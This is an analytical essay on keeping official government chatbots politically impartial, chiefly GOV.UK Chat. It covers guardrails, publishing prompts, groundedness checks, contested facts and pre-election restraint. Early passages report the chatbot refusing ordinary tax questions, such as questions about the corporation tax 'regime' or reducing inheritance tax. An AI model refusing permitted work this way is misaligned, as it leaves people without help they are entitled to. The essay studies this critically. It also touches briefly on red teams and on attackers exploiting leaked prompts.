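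The refusal concerned one of the chatbot's main subjects, since corporation tax is a tax on company profits and the government was about to test the chatbot on up to 15,000 business users. The cause is unclear. A model may have associated "regime" with hostile talk about governments, although in tax law the word just means a set of rules. The search may also have found no suitable page, or the question may have been too broad. A tester could compare these explanations by asking about the corporation tax "rules" and then about the "regime" for some uncontroversial licence, several times each. If only the word "regime" produced refusals, the most likely cause would be the classifier or the output check.

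When the Government Digital Service added its output check in July 2024, it noted that it would need to assess cases where the check wrongly blocked an output, but its record of that decision does not include a rate for these errors.

Which? found another kind of refusal in the 2026 version. After three failed attempts to ask how to reduce inheritance tax, Ruby Flanagan asked instead about reducing the value of her estate, and the chatbot still declined. These refusals apparently came from the rule against professional advice and had nothing to do with politics. But the two kinds of refusal look alike to the user, and the parties disagree about inheritance tax, so someone who got several refusals could easily suspect a political motive.

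Isolated tests cannot show how common any of this is. The Government Digital Service reports that its chatbot answers 88% of questions within its scope, which leaves about one in eight unanswered. That rate already reflects one improvement. Because some questions went unanswered in its web pilot, the service changed the chatbot to ask users to clarify ambiguous wording, which would also have been a sensible response to "regime". The service does not break down the unanswered questions by cause, so an overcautious rule could have blocked a tiny or a substantial share of them. Answering more questions is not always an improvement, because some of the worst results in LITRG's tests of tax questions were confident wrong answers.

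### Who could decide

Most of the people who currently decide what GOV.UK Chat treats as political also build it. The Government Digital Service developed the guardrails in consultation with content designers, legal advisers and red teams, who try to make a system misbehave. According to Baroness Lloyd's answer in Parallel Parliament, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, a government research body, helped to implement them. These people know a lot about security and clear writing, but neither account mentions a specialist in political impartiality or anyone from outside government who might have objected to the definition.

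Ministers have the best claim to democratic legitimacy, since voters can remove them, and they are entitled to decide the government's policy. But they also have by far the worst incentive, because a minister who drew up the list of controversial subjects could include a missed migration target and leave out the opposition's old failures. Few ministers would know anything about classifiers, although they could take advice.

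Civil servants know the guidance, have practised this kind of judgement for years and are bound by the Civil Service Code. But they are likely to be too cautious and choose the stricter setting, because a partisan answer may end up in a newspaper and on a minister's desk, whereas somebody who can't get an explanation of corporation tax usually just gives up. They would also be deciding how much the public may ask without having been elected to do so.

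The supplier understands the model best but has the weakest claim to settle a question about British public life. It would want to keep the contract and avoid offending other customers, which gives it a reason to be cautious but little reason to be fair. It still cannot be left out altogether, because if officials write "no political rhetoric" into a rule without defining it, the model's training largely determines what the phrase covers.

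An independent regulator would have better incentives. Ofcom is the obvious model, because it publishes a code, guidance and decisions, and broadcasters can challenge them. Its slides record ten investigations into news and current affairs programmes on RT, the Russian state-funded channel. RT went to court over the resulting decisions and lost in 2020. A regulator's authority comes from Parliament, though ministers are usually involved in its senior appointments. It would be too slow to rule on individual questions, so it would have to approve the definition in advance and hear complaints afterwards.

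A citizens' panel, a group of ordinary people chosen by lot, would have no career to protect or party to please. It could judge whether an answer seemed to take sides, which is close to the German court's test of how a reasonable citizen would understand the words. But it would be the wrong body to decide whether vaccines are safe, because a majority vote among 50 randomly chosen people is not evidence about medicine. Holding such a vote would also bring back the behavioural criterion. Whoever chose the panel's cases and briefed its members could also influence the outcome.

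No candidate does well on all three of expertise, legitimacy and incentive, so it makes sense to divide the work. Officials could draft the definition, and ministers could lay it before Parliament, as they do with changes to the Civil Service Code. A regulator could then audit the error rates and hear citizens' complaints, with a panel reviewing a sample of refusals. On factual questions, officials should defer to the statisticians and scientific bodies that hold the evidence. This would cost more than leaving everything to the product team, but the expense is probably justified for a service meant for the whole country.

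### Publishing the rules

Outsiders can scrutinise the rules only if they can read them. British government services are supposed to publish their source code, but the team behind GOV.UK Chat decided in January 2025 to keep the chatbot's prompts private. The Government Digital Service's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) gives two reasons. Testing had shown that attackers who could read the prompts would gain "a significant advantage" in making the system misbehave. The prompts also contain inflammatory examples of what the chatbot must not write, which could embarrass the service.

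The private material was about 80 kilobytes, or roughly 13,000 words if it were all ordinary prose. The team also removed it from the code's history before publication, so outsiders cannot compare earlier versions.

The security argument is good, but it applies mainly to exact wording. Someone who has the full text of a check can rewrite an attack until it gets through. An attacker would probably gain much less from learning that "the chatbot gives the government's reasons for a policy and does not say whether they are right". School guidance and the Broadcasting Code are public, and this has not made teachers and broadcasters impossible to regulate. The team could leave out the embarrassing examples.

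Disclosure has some risks even at this level. Campaigners who knew the definition might phrase questions to provoke a refusal and then complain of censorship. Officials might also become reluctant to correct a bad rule if every correction made news. These risks seem smaller than those of secrecy, because people who cannot see the rules have no good way to tell whether a classifier is clumsy or biased.

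A reasonable compromise would be to publish the definition, worked examples and error rates, but show the exact prompts only to an auditor with security clearance. The service should also publish a dated log of changes, including who requested each one and why. An entry might read: "The chatbot no longer treats 'regime' as a sign of a political question. The content team requested this after finding 40 wrongly blocked questions about tax." An attacker could do little with that, and a business owner who had asked about corporation tax would learn what had gone wrong.

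## When contested policy is presented as settled fact

If a classifier lets a political question through, the chatbot can take a side by stating a minister's judgement in the same tone as a rate or a deadline. This can happen even when every part of the system works as designed, because its builders mostly check its answers against the government's own pages.

The Government Digital Service counts a GOV.UK Chat answer as grounded if it strictly follows the retrieved content, and it also checks facts against GOV.UK. Neither check can detect a fault in an answer if the GOV.UK page it draws on has the same fault.

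Suppose a tester splits each answer into claims and scores groundedness as the share of claims that the retrieved passages support. A department's page on the fuel tax makes four claims: the tax will cut pollution, it will pay for road repairs, it is fair, and the average driver will pay £2 a week. An answer that repeats all four scores 100%. A better answer would add that rural drivers will pay £4 a week, a figure government statisticians have published on another site. It would score only 80%, because the retrieved page supports just four of its five claims. A team that kept adjusting its chatbot to raise this score would gradually make its answers less balanced.

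The score is also the same for "the tax is fair" and "the government considers the tax fair", because the department's page supports both. A tester who cares about the difference needs another measure, such as the share of an answer's contestable claims that the chatbot attributes to someone.

### What a summary leaves out

Summarising can remove the qualifications that make a statement accurate. An official might write, "In March the Treasury estimated that the tax could cut traffic by 4%." A chatbot asked what the tax will do might shorten this to "The tax will cut traffic by 4%", which drops the date, the source and the word "could". Suppose, for illustration, that each of these had a 90% chance of being kept. All three would then be kept about 73% of the time. The official's page is often itself a summary of a longer document, and after two rounds of summarising at the same rate, the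 figure would be about 53%. A team could measure the real rate by picking 200 sentences of guidance that contain a hedge, a date or an attribution, asking the chatbot a question that each sentence answers, and counting how many of these details appear in its answers.

The chat format makes these losses harder to notice. Someone who searches for the fuel tax sees a press release, a statistical bulletin and a committee report, each with its own publisher and date, and may notice that they disagree. A chatbot merges them into one reply, and the reader has to open the links underneath to learn which sentence came from the press release.

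When LITRG tested GOV.UK Chat in May 2026, it asked whether £5,000 of bank interest meant doing a tax return. The chatbot correctly replied that this was below the £10,000 threshold for savings income, then warned that other circumstances could still require a return. Its answer about the winter fuel payment was overstated, because it gave a flat "No" and mentioned the income condition only later. The tests suggested that the chatbot was less accurate on tax than the government's overall figure of 90%, although LITRG acknowledged that its sample was much smaller.

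Some qualifications are missing from the material the model uses. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, points out in *Government’s AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026) that the chatbot uses the tax authority's public guidance and not its manuals, so it may be unsuitable for complex questions. If an official has left an exception out of the guidance to keep it readable, the chatbot cannot restore it.

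### Simplexity

In *Simplexity* (2025), the American law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky say that simplexity occurs when a government gives "clear and simple explanations of the law without highlighting its underlying complexity" and without simplifying the law itself.

Blank and Osofsky's best examples come from the Interactive Tax Assistant of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. The assistant is a decision tree that asks set questions and gives answers staff wrote in advance. *Automated Agencies* (2023) reports that it had more than five million visits in 2020. It did not use a language model, so simplexity is older than the current chatbots and will not disappear when models stop generating false information.

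In one example, a car salesman wants to know whether he can deduct the cost of a business degree from his taxable income. The assistant asks whether he needs the degree to meet the minimum requirements of his trade. He says no and answers a few more questions, and the assistant tells him the cost is deductible. The IRS has often challenged such deductions in court, winning some cases and losing others, but the assistant does not indicate that the law is unsettled. It also never asks why he wants the degree.

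In another example, a student has a swimming scholarship that requires her to compete and attend fundraising events. Her parents tell the assistant that all of it was payment for required services, and the assistant answers that it is taxable. But under a 1977 IRS ruling, an athletic scholarship is not taxable if the university would keep paying it even if the student could not take part. The assistant does not ask whether the university would do so, so the family might pay tax they do not owe.

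The salesman would have little protection if the IRS later fined him. The IRS assistant's answers do not bind the agency, and they are not among the authorities a taxpayer can cite to show a reasonable basis for a deduction. In *Exceptional Cases*, a response to the professors' book, Cauble (2025) also notes that people misled by informal guidance have limited legal relief.

Officials told Blank and Osofsky in 2021 interviews that they wrote the answers this way because users had little ability or inclination to read complicated material. This is a fair point, because most people who use the assistant have no lawyer, and a plain answer that is usually right helps them more than a statute they will not read. American law also requires agencies to write clearly. But one more sentence in the salesman's answer would have disclosed the dispute: "The IRS has challenged some deductions like this,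 and courts have decided both ways."

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent agency that recommends improvements to federal procedure, commissioned the professors' study and adopted its own recommendations, *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies*, in June 2022. It asked agencies to weigh the risk of oversimplifying the law and to be open about the limits of their advice where the law is unsettled or depends heavily on the facts. It also asked them to date their tools, keep a public archive explaining each update, and let users obtain a written record of the conversation.

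ACUS asked agencies only to consider whether to protect people from penalties if they relied in good faith on a tool's wrong answer, and to announce their position prominently. Blank and Osofsky go further and would have agencies grant that protection whenever the reliance was reasonable. Their proposal seems fairer, since the agency chose the wording and is in the best position to know when the law is unsettled.

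These recommendations concern law. Contested policy differs because a court may eventually settle when a business degree is deductible, but not whether the fuel tax is fair. The remedy is similar, and perhaps easier to apply to policy, because officials need legal expertise to recognise that a rule is unsettled but only have to follow the news to know that people disagree about fuel tax.

### The vaccine page, before and after

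Suppose that on 18 November 2025 a parent asked a chatbot restricted to federal health pages whether vaccines cause autism. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, had a page on this question called *Autism and Vaccines*. The first key point in a copy from that August is that studies "have shown that there is no link", so a chatbot that based its answer on the page would have told the parent no.

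The agency rewrote the page the next day, according to HealthDay's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage* (2025). In the new text of *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC calls its old statement "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that research has not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism. On 20 November the same chatbot, with the same model and system prompt, would have told the parent that a link was possible. Both answers would have scored 100% for groundedness, although the scientific evidence had not changed in those two days.

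Much of the new page consists of statements that are accurate individually but misleading together. The CDC quotes a 2012 scientific review, which found the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link between autism and the vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The quotation is accurate, but it describes a shortage of studies, not a sign of danger. A study can rule out only effects large enough for it to detect. The new page also omits a 2013 study that the old one cited. That study found that in their first two years, children with and without autism had received the same total amount of antigen, the part of a vaccine that prompts the body to make antibodies.

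A large Danish study found no increased risk of developmental disorders from aluminium in vaccines. The CDC page mentions this, but adds that the study's supplementary tables show a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome for each extra milligram of aluminium among children born between 2007 and 2018. A chatbot could seriously mislead readers by repeating the 67% figure without the overall result, and its answer would still pass a groundedness check.

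The layout could also cause problems. The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", is still there with an asterisk, and a footnote explains that the agency kept it because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. Software that splits pages at their headings could easily put the footnote in a different passage. The model would then receive the heading and the text disputing it, with nothing to explain the contradiction, and could base either answer on that passage. HealthDay also reported that other federal health pages still denied a link, so the parent's answer might have depended on which page the search ranked first.

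The page has since changed again. *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reported in July that the updated version still described the claim as not evidence-based. A month later, *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that the health secretary's own research had yet to produce evidence of a link.

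Attributing the claim to the CDC would not have been enough to fix the answer of 20 November. "The CDC says a link is possible" is accurate, but many parents think of the CDC as a scientific body, so its name makes the claim more persuasive. A better reply would be: "Large studies have found no link. The CDC changed its page on 19 November to say that studies have not ruled one out." This gives the evidence and also reports the department's position, as an official should. But a chatbot that could retrieve only the new page would have had trouble supporting the statement that large studies have found no link.

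### Was "Rwanda is safe" a fact?

In November 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled against the government's plan to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda. Laura Devine's *Safety of Rwanda Act 2024 passes into law* (2024) explains that the plan breached international law because of the risk of refoulement, or returning refugees to a country where they face persecution. The government signed a new treaty with Rwanda, and in April 2024 the UK Parliament passed the *Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Act 2024* (2024). Section 2 requires every decision-maker to "conclusively treat" Rwanda as safe.

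An official chatbot asked in May 2024 whether Rwanda was safe for asylum seekers could have cited an Act of Parliament in support of "yes", but section 2 of that Act governs how the home secretary, immigration officers, courts and tribunals decide cases, and a chatbot is none of these. The law often requires people to treat something as true whether or not it is. For example, it may treat a letter as delivered two days after posting, so that a deadline can start to run, even if the letter is lost. A clerk can explain that rule without telling the addressee that the letter arrived, and a chatbot could likewise explain section 2 without saying that Rwanda is safe.

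One version of the bill on the UK Parliament's website required decision-makers to treat Rwanda as safe "unless presented with credible evidence to the contrary", which would have let an asylum seeker try to prove that Rwanda was dangerous. The enacted section omits those words, so evidence about Rwanda's general safety could not change the decision. Because the rule applies whatever the evidence shows, it is not evidence that Rwanda is safe.

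The Act also gives "safe country" a technical meaning. According to the Solicitors Journal, it means a country to which Britain may remove people without breaching any of its obligations under international law. A tourist who asks whether Rwanda is safe wants to know about crime and disease, but a chatbot that found the Act instead of the foreign travel advice would confidently answer a question about removals.

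Ministers were entitled to pursue the policy of sending people to Rwanda, and officials had to carry it out, but whether those people would be safe remained a disputed question of fact. The Supreme Court had relied partly on evidence from the UN refugee agency, which it thought deserved particular weight because of the agency's experience of Rwanda's asylum system. According to Solicitors Journal's *The Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Act 2024*, the agency later concluded that the new treaty and the Act were still incompatible with refugee law.

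Summaries can easily blur these distinctions, including summaries written by people. *Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Act 2024*, a summary from the Belgian university UCLouvain, describes Rwanda's safety as "an established fact to the extent that" courts may not hear challenges that dispute it. The qualification keeps the sentence roughly right. A chatbot that left out everything after "fact" would present a limit on what courts may hear as a finding that Rwanda is safe.

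### Three versions of one answer

The chatbot could have answered the question about asylum seekers in May 2024 in three ways.

| Version | Answer | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | Yes, Rwanda is a safe country for asylum seekers. | 9 |
| Attribution to the government | The government considers Rwanda safe for asylum seekers, and the law requires immigration officers and courts to treat it as safe. | 21 |
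| Attribution with the dispute noted | The government considers Rwanda safe for asylum seekers, and the law requires immigration officers and courts to treat it as safe. In 2023 the Supreme Court found that people sent there risked being returned to danger. The government says a new treaty has removed that risk, but the UN refugee agency disagrees. | 52 |

The bare assertion is the clearest of the three, but it takes the government's side on a disputed fact. It would also have become outdated when the Labour government elected that July dropped the plan.

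Attribution adds 12 words, from which an asylum seeker learns that an immigration officer must treat Rwanda as safe whatever the officer thinks. The bare assertion leaves this out, and it may be the most useful part of the answer for someone facing removal. The attributed version still omits the court's finding, so a reader could assume that nobody with authority disagreed.

The longest version is the most honest, but it is nearly six times as long as the bare assertion. Somebody who reads only the first line will miss the dispute, so the attribution has to come at the start, as it does here. The extra length matters less across the whole service. If only 2% of questions needed the longest version, the average answer would grow by less than one word.

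A greater danger is that builders make the chatbot attribute every statement to the government or mention a dispute about it. "The government considers the filing deadline to be 31 January" would make people wonder whether they could safely file in February. Presenting a settled question as disputed does similar harm, since a parent who reads that "some people disagree" about vaccines and autism may think the evidence is evenly divided. Builders should have the chatbot attribute only judgements to the government, and mention a dispute only when leaving it out would misrepresent the evidence.

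Ministers could fairly complain that a government chatbot was publicising their critics if it added the opposition's view to every answer, because a civil servant explaining a policy does not do that. But a ruling by the country's highest court is part of the public record, and an official who left it out when someone asked about safety would be ignoring an inconvenient fact. The UN agency's view also belongs in the answer, because the court had given weight to the agency's evidence on the same question.

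### Which documents should come first

A chatbot can mention a dispute only if its search finds a document that records it. GOV.UK Chat already weights documents by type, so its builders could rank independent statistics and court rulings above ministerial pages. This would work well for the fuel tax, because a driver who asked what the tax costs rural households would get the statisticians' figure before the department's account of why the tax is fair.

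The same ranking would work badly for other questions. If the driver asks why the government introduced the tax, the ministerial page is the best source. Court rulings are even harder to rank, because Parliament can change the law after a judgment. A chatbot that put the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling above the 2024 Act would have misinformed asylum seekers about the rule officers had to apply to them, but one that always preferred the newest document would have left out the court's finding about danger. Even an accurate summary of a single ruling can overstate how settled the law is, as the cases on business degrees show.

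The ranking should therefore depend on what the user wants to know. If they ask what the law requires, the current statute and any rulings that interpret it should come first. If they ask what has happened or is likely to happen, statistics and findings of fact should come first. If they ask what the government intends and why, ministers' own pages should come first. The chatbot already classifies each question before it searches, so it could pass that classification to the ranking step. It would sometimes misclassify a question, but the right document might still appear lower in the results, where the model could use it.

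A weakness of ranking sources by publisher is that an agency's reputation rests on its past work, and a government can change how the agency works much faster than officials revise the ranking. Before November 2025, almost anyone listing trustworthy scientific sources for an American chatbot would have put the CDC near the top, and the CDC's rewritten vaccine page would have kept that position.

Officials could instead watch for reversals by keeping a set of factual questions, putting them to the chatbot whenever a department changes a page, and having a person check any answer that flips from no to yes. Most edits, such as a new tax rate each April, would need no further action. If the department had reversed a claim about the evidence, staff would face an awkward choice. Keeping the new page out of the chatbot's index could amount to obstructing ministers, but adding it without telling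 the public about the change could mislead them.

They could include the changed page with a note: "The CDC changed this page on 19 November 2025. It previously stated that studies had found no link." An official can write this without judging the science, and the same kind of note would work if a later government changed the page back. It resembles the archive of explained updates that ACUS recommended in 2022, but the parent would see the change in the answer itself.

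## Restraint before elections

An answer that is accurate, marked with its date and properly attributed can still help the governing party if a department promotes it just before a vote. Many governments therefore observe a pre-election period, the weeks before a vote when officials limit publicity and announcements. In Britain it is also called purdah.

Officials must not take political sides at any time of year. Pre-election rules also limit the timing and volume of what departments publish. A department may publish a fair leaflet about hospital waiting lists in February, but if it posts the same leaflet to every household a week before polling day, it competes with the candidates for attention on a subject they are arguing about. The Cabinet Office's *General election guidance 2024* (2024), the latest British rules for a general election, warns that material which "would be accepted as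 objective in ordinary times" may draw criticism during a campaign.

### Departments, councils and agencies

In 2024 the British election period ran from 25 May to polling day on 4 July. Ministers stayed in charge and routine business continued. Officials could still give facts about existing policy to anyone who asked, but they had to leave questions about new manifesto promises, and comparisons between parties, to the parties. They could not estimate the cost of the opposition's plans.

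The rules are lighter for local and devolved elections, because the UK government stays in office whatever the result. For the votes of 7 May 2026, the Cabinet Office's *May 2026 Elections* (2026) asked officials to take special care in relation to Scotland from 26 March, Wales from 8 April and English councils from 16 April.

Section 2 of the Local Government Act 1986, in *Part II Local Authority Publicity* (1986), forbids councils at any time of year to publish material that "appears to be designed to affect public support for a political party". Timing is one factor in judging the material, so the same text could be lawful in January and unlawful in late April. Under a publicity code issued under the Act, councils should take particular care from the notice of an election until polling day. In 2026 this period began by 30 March, according to the Local Government Association, which represents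 councils. The association suggests that councils ask whether a reasonable person could conclude that they were spending public money to influence the result.

Australia's caretaker period begins when the House of Representatives is dissolved. It ends when the election result is clear or, if the government changes, when the new one takes office, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Guidance on Caretaker Conventions* (2021). Its main purpose is to stop an outgoing government from binding its successor. The current edition also distinguishes active from passive distribution. Agencies should not send out material that promotes government policy, but they may leave it on display or give it to people who request it.

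| Rules | Pages already online | New web material | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| British departments, general election | Stay up; officials may point to them if asked | Essential facts and corrections, no new campaigns | No posts commenting on government policy |
| Councils | Stay up unless they appear designed to affect support for a party | Nothing on politically controversial matters | Same test as other publicity |
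| Australian agencies | Mostly stay up, with exceptions such as recent ministerial attacks on the opposition | Facts and existing policy, without attacks on the opposition | Agencies may stop posting or close comments |

The Cabinet Office's guidance for the May 2026 elections does not mention AI, although it was last updated on 2 March, less than a month before GOV.UK Chat opened. The communications rules of 2024, the Local Government Association's guide and the Australian chapter on election activities don't mention it either. The Australian omission may reflect the age of the advice, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet describes as "identical in most respects" to that of 2021. The nearest provisions are a British instruction to discontinue "news tickers and other mechanisms" and an Australian one to review "online engagement tools", which would presumably include chatbots,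 when the caretaker period begins.

### The American position, and two launches

The Hatch Act's limits on federal employees are the same all year, including before elections, and they do not cover the president or vice president, as the Campaign Legal Center's *Enforcing the Hatch Act in the Lead-Up to the 2026 Midterms* points out. The center, a campaign group, cites Julián Castro, President Obama's housing secretary, who broke the law in 2016 by praising Hillary Clinton's candidacy in an official interview.

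Automated messages have already led to complaints under the Hatch Act. In October 2025, Michigan Public's *Democrats take legal aim at 'the Radical Left' language during shutdown* (2025) reported that some Democrats and a federal workers' union believed that website banners and automated email replies blaming Democrats for the shutdown violated the Act. The court that ruled on the Education Department's emails did not settle whether they violated it, because it decided the case on free speech grounds. JURIST's *Judge rules US Education Department violated workers’ rights with partisan shutdown emails* (2025) reports that the government had argued that the dispute belonged first with administrative bodies, including the Office of Special Counsel, which enforces the Act. The judge replied that the shutdown had effectively made that option unavailable.

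The Office of Special Counsel's *Hatch Act Advisory Opinions* lists opinions on social media, email and teleworking, but no title refers to AI or chatbots. Enforcement can also be slow. On 20 August 2026, less than eleven weeks before the midterm elections, CREW, another campaign group, was still asking the office to resolve several complaints about senior appointees (*Outstanding Complaints regarding Hatch Act Violations by Senior Political Appointees*, 2026). The office might well not rule on a complaint about a partisan chatbot until after the election.

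President Trump launched America.gov five weeks before those midterms. Under Britain's rules for a general election, a prime minister would almost certainly have had to postpone the launch. No American rule required the president to wait, and a portal for passports and benefits does not become campaign material just because a candidate's ally opens it. That September, however, the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint about taxpayer-funded advertisements touting Trump that it said may have violated the Hatch Act.

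The timing of GOV.UK Chat's release was more discreet. It opened quietly on 26 March, the day special care began for the Scottish election, and launched officially on 14 May, a week after polling day. The dates do not prove that officials planned around the elections, since teams often release software quietly before they promote it. An announcement in April might even have been acceptable, because the chatbot mostly covers subjects that councils do not control.

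### Old pages, new sentences

The British rules let existing pages stay online because the public could already read them before the campaign. Officials may direct an enquirer to such a page but may not otherwise draw attention to it. A chatbot's reply falls somewhere between existing and new material, because its facts come from pages that have been online for months but its wording has not been published before.

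A reply from GOV.UK Chat is probably closest to a clerk's letter answering an enquiry, which the rules allow. But under the 2024 guidance officials should give "consistent factual information", and a language model can give two people different answers to the same question, as users of America.gov found. Local offices should also refer doubtful enquiries to more senior officials, if necessary as far as the department's top official, but GOV.UK Chat replies without consulting anyone.

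Pre-election rules also limit volume. British officials may hand out small numbers of leaflets on request during a campaign, but need approval for bulk supplies. NHS England's *Pre-election guidance for NHS organisations* (2026) has a similar rule for printed material promoting contentious policies. A chatbot might give the same paragraph about waiting lists to 50,000 people in the last week of a campaign, which would closely resemble a bulk mailing even though each person had asked for the information.

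The Act that governs council publicity defines it as a communication "addressed to the public at large or to a section of the public". A council could argue that a chatbot's private reply to one resident does not meet this definition. The argument is weak if the council has invited every resident to use the chatbot and the same instructions shape every reply. Buying the service from a company would not help the council's case, because the Act also covers material that a council arranges for others to publish.

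### The Indian WhatsApp order

India's Election Commission had to deal with automated government messages in March 2024. The commission announced the general election dates on 16 March, which brought its Model Code of Conduct into force. Under the code, the party in power must not use public money or official media to publicise its achievements for electoral gain.

People nevertheless kept receiving WhatsApp messages from a government account called Viksit Bharat Sampark. The messages carried a letter from the prime minister, Narendra Modi, promoting the government's welfare schemes and asking for feedback. The electronics and information technology ministry said that it had sent the messages before the code took effect and that some might have arrived late because of technical limitations. On 21 March the commission told the ministry to stop delivering them immediately and to report on its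 compliance.

The ministry's explanation resembles the British rule that existing material can stay in place, but the commission was concerned with what voters were still receiving. A chatbot raises the same problem if an official writes "mention the government's record investment in hospitals" into its system prompt in February. The instruction predates the campaign, but the chatbot will keep giving the message to new people until polling day.

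The order is an imperfect precedent for chatbots because the Indian government chose the recipients and sent them messages, whereas people have to open a chatbot and ask it something. It would be a much closer precedent for an official app that sent its users notifications about the government's achievements.

### Waiting lists, a week before polling

Suppose that a week before a British general election, someone asks GOV.UK Chat, "What has the government done about waiting lists?" Suppose too that the list stood at 7.4 million when the government took office, later peaked at 7.7 million and is now 7.5 million. The chatbot could truthfully reply that the list has fallen by 200,000 from its peak or that it has grown by 100,000 under this government. The governing party will presumably use the first figure in its leaflets, and the opposition will use the second.

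Officials could leave the chatbot on. The question is about existing policy, so the rules would allow either a human official or a chatbot to answer it by giving all three figures with their dates, describing the measures in force and linking to the published pages. But nobody checks the chatbot's reply before the user sees it. If staff discovered in an ordinary month that it had been quoting only the fall of 200,000, they could correct it without much harm done. A week before polling, some people who read that answer may vote before the correction reaches them.

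A second option is to freeze the chatbot's documents and instructions when the period begins. The Scottish Government did something like this with its website in 2026, when a banner on *Scottish Parliament Election* said that the site "won't be routinely updated". A freeze would prevent anyone from adding a flattering line to the prompt mid-campaign. The wording of the answers could still vary, because the model would generate each one afresh.

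A complete freeze would also make some answers wrong. Statisticians keep publishing their regular figures during a campaign. If a release ten days before polling put the list at 7.6 million, a frozen chatbot would still quote 7.5 million, an error in the government's favour. It would make more sense to freeze the system prompt, ranking weights, guardrails and model version but allow factual updates. GOV.UK already has a procedure for this. The Government Digital Service's *General elections* allows the service to make small factual changes to its main guidance pages on request, but requires a director's approval for bigger ones.

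Officials could instead narrow the chatbot's topics. It would answer any question about the government's record with a fixed text: "During the election period this service does not describe the government's record. NHS England publishes the latest waiting-list figures here." The rules permit this kind of signposting, everybody would get the same words, and a lawyer could approve them beforehand. But "How long will I wait for a hip operation?" sounds like a question about the record and deserves a proper answer. A classifier that screens questions by topic would wrongly block some patients, so officials would need to test it on such questions before the campaign.

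A narrower chatbot would also have to decline questions about the opposition's plan for waiting lists, though the rules on costing such plans differ by country. British departments are not allowed to cost opposition policies during the election period, but Australia's Treasury and finance department cost both the government's and the opposition's announced commitments, and agencies may put the costings on their websites. An Australian chatbot could therefore cite an official costing of the opposition's plan, provided it treated the government's promises in the same way.

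The last option is to switch the chatbot off. This would prevent it from saying anything partisan, but people with questions about benefits or driving licences would lose a service they rely on, and the guidance requires routine public services to continue. Removing the chatbot could also affect the campaign. The May 2026 guidance warns that postponing an announcement might itself influence the outcome. If the chatbot had been telling people that the waiting list had grown, switching it off a week before the vote would look like suppression. Switching it off is easier to defend when it has a serious fault that staff cannot repair in time.

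It is probably best to keep the chatbot running, freeze its instructions, continue updating its facts and have it answer questions about the government's record with the fixed text. Officials should also remove any promotional lines before the freeze, or they will repeat the Indian ministry's mistake. The fixed text is less useful than a good answer, but during those few weeks voters can get information about waiting lists from almost any other source.

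After a change of government, GOV.UK can put older pages into "history mode", which labels them as the work of a previous government. A chatbot that uses these pages would need to keep that label. Otherwise, it could attribute the previous government's policy on waiting lists to the new ministers.

### Questions about voting

Restraint should not extend to basic information about how to vote, which people need most during a campaign. The Local Government Association points out that councils have a duty to publicise the election and explain how to register.

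The question "Where do I vote?" has one right answer for each address, and a wrong answer can stop someone from voting. An official chatbot should take the polling station from the official record for the user's postcode and display it unchanged. Answers about identification need similar care because voters must show photo ID at a UK general election but not at a Scottish Parliament election, and a model could give the rule for the wrong one.

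General-purpose chatbots have made mistakes of this sort. Demos, a British think tank, tested ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and Replika on a single day before the 2026 Scottish election. Local Government Lawyer reported that the errors included the wrong date for polling day, wrong advice about ID, a candidate who did not exist, and invented expenses and nepotism scandals. One day's testing cannot show how often such errors occur, and none of the five was an official chatbot. But a government that offered a similar model as its own, without tying its answers to official records, would risk the same mistakes.

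Councils may publish candidates' names and parties, so a council chatbot can answer the question "Who is standing?" The main danger is an incomplete list. If nine people are standing and the chatbot names only "the main candidates", it treats the others unfairly, which no council officer would be allowed to do. It should list all nine in the order on the ballot paper.

An official chatbot should never answer "Whom should I vote for?", and there is evidence that other chatbots answer it badly. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat as voting aids in October 2025, shortly before a parliamentary election. It gave the chatbots profiles of voters whose views matched particular parties, and compared their advice with that of established Dutch voting aids, websites that match people's opinions to party positions.

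The chatbots put either the radical-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. An aid that correctly matched an equal number of profiles to each of the 15 parties then in parliament would have put one of those two first about 13% of the time. Some parties, including the Christian Democrats, almost never came first, even when the profile fitted them.

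The authority compared the effect to a vacuum cleaner, with left-leaning voters drawn towards GroenLinks-PvdA and right-leaning ones towards the PVV. The chatbots' advice reflected voters' views, but too crudely to distinguish between similar parties. Someone close to the Christian Democrats could have been advised to vote for a much more radical party. The authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice, partly because nobody can check how they arrive at it, whereas the established aids come with an explanation of their methods.

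People can ask for voting advice without using the word "vote". To answer "Which party would cut waiting lists fastest?", a government chatbot would have to compare manifestos, which British officials must leave to the parties. It can tell the voter that it does not compare parties' policies and suggest reading their manifestos.

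## Equal treatment of the people who ask

A voter who asks an official chatbot to compare manifestos should get the same polite refusal whichever party they support. This is a duty to the voter, whereas political impartiality is about parties and governments. Equal treatment is the part of general impartiality that concerns individuals. It requires that everyone gets an equally useful answer, unless a relevant difference in their circumstances calls for something else.

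### What the law requires

Section 29 of Britain's *Equality Act 2010* forbids anyone providing a service to the public from discriminating against a person by withholding it. Subsection (6) extends the ban to public functions that are not services, and the Act's explanatory notes give law enforcement and tax collection as examples. An official chatbot looks like a service, but even if it were not, the ban would probably cover it as a public function.

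The Equality Act protects only certain characteristics, including age, disability, race, sex, and religion or belief. Support for a political party is not one of them, although "belief" can cover some political philosophies. A chatbot that gave Conservatives worse answers about pensions might therefore break the Civil Service Code without breaking the Act.

Section 149, the public sector equality duty, requires public authorities to have ["due regard"](#) to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups.

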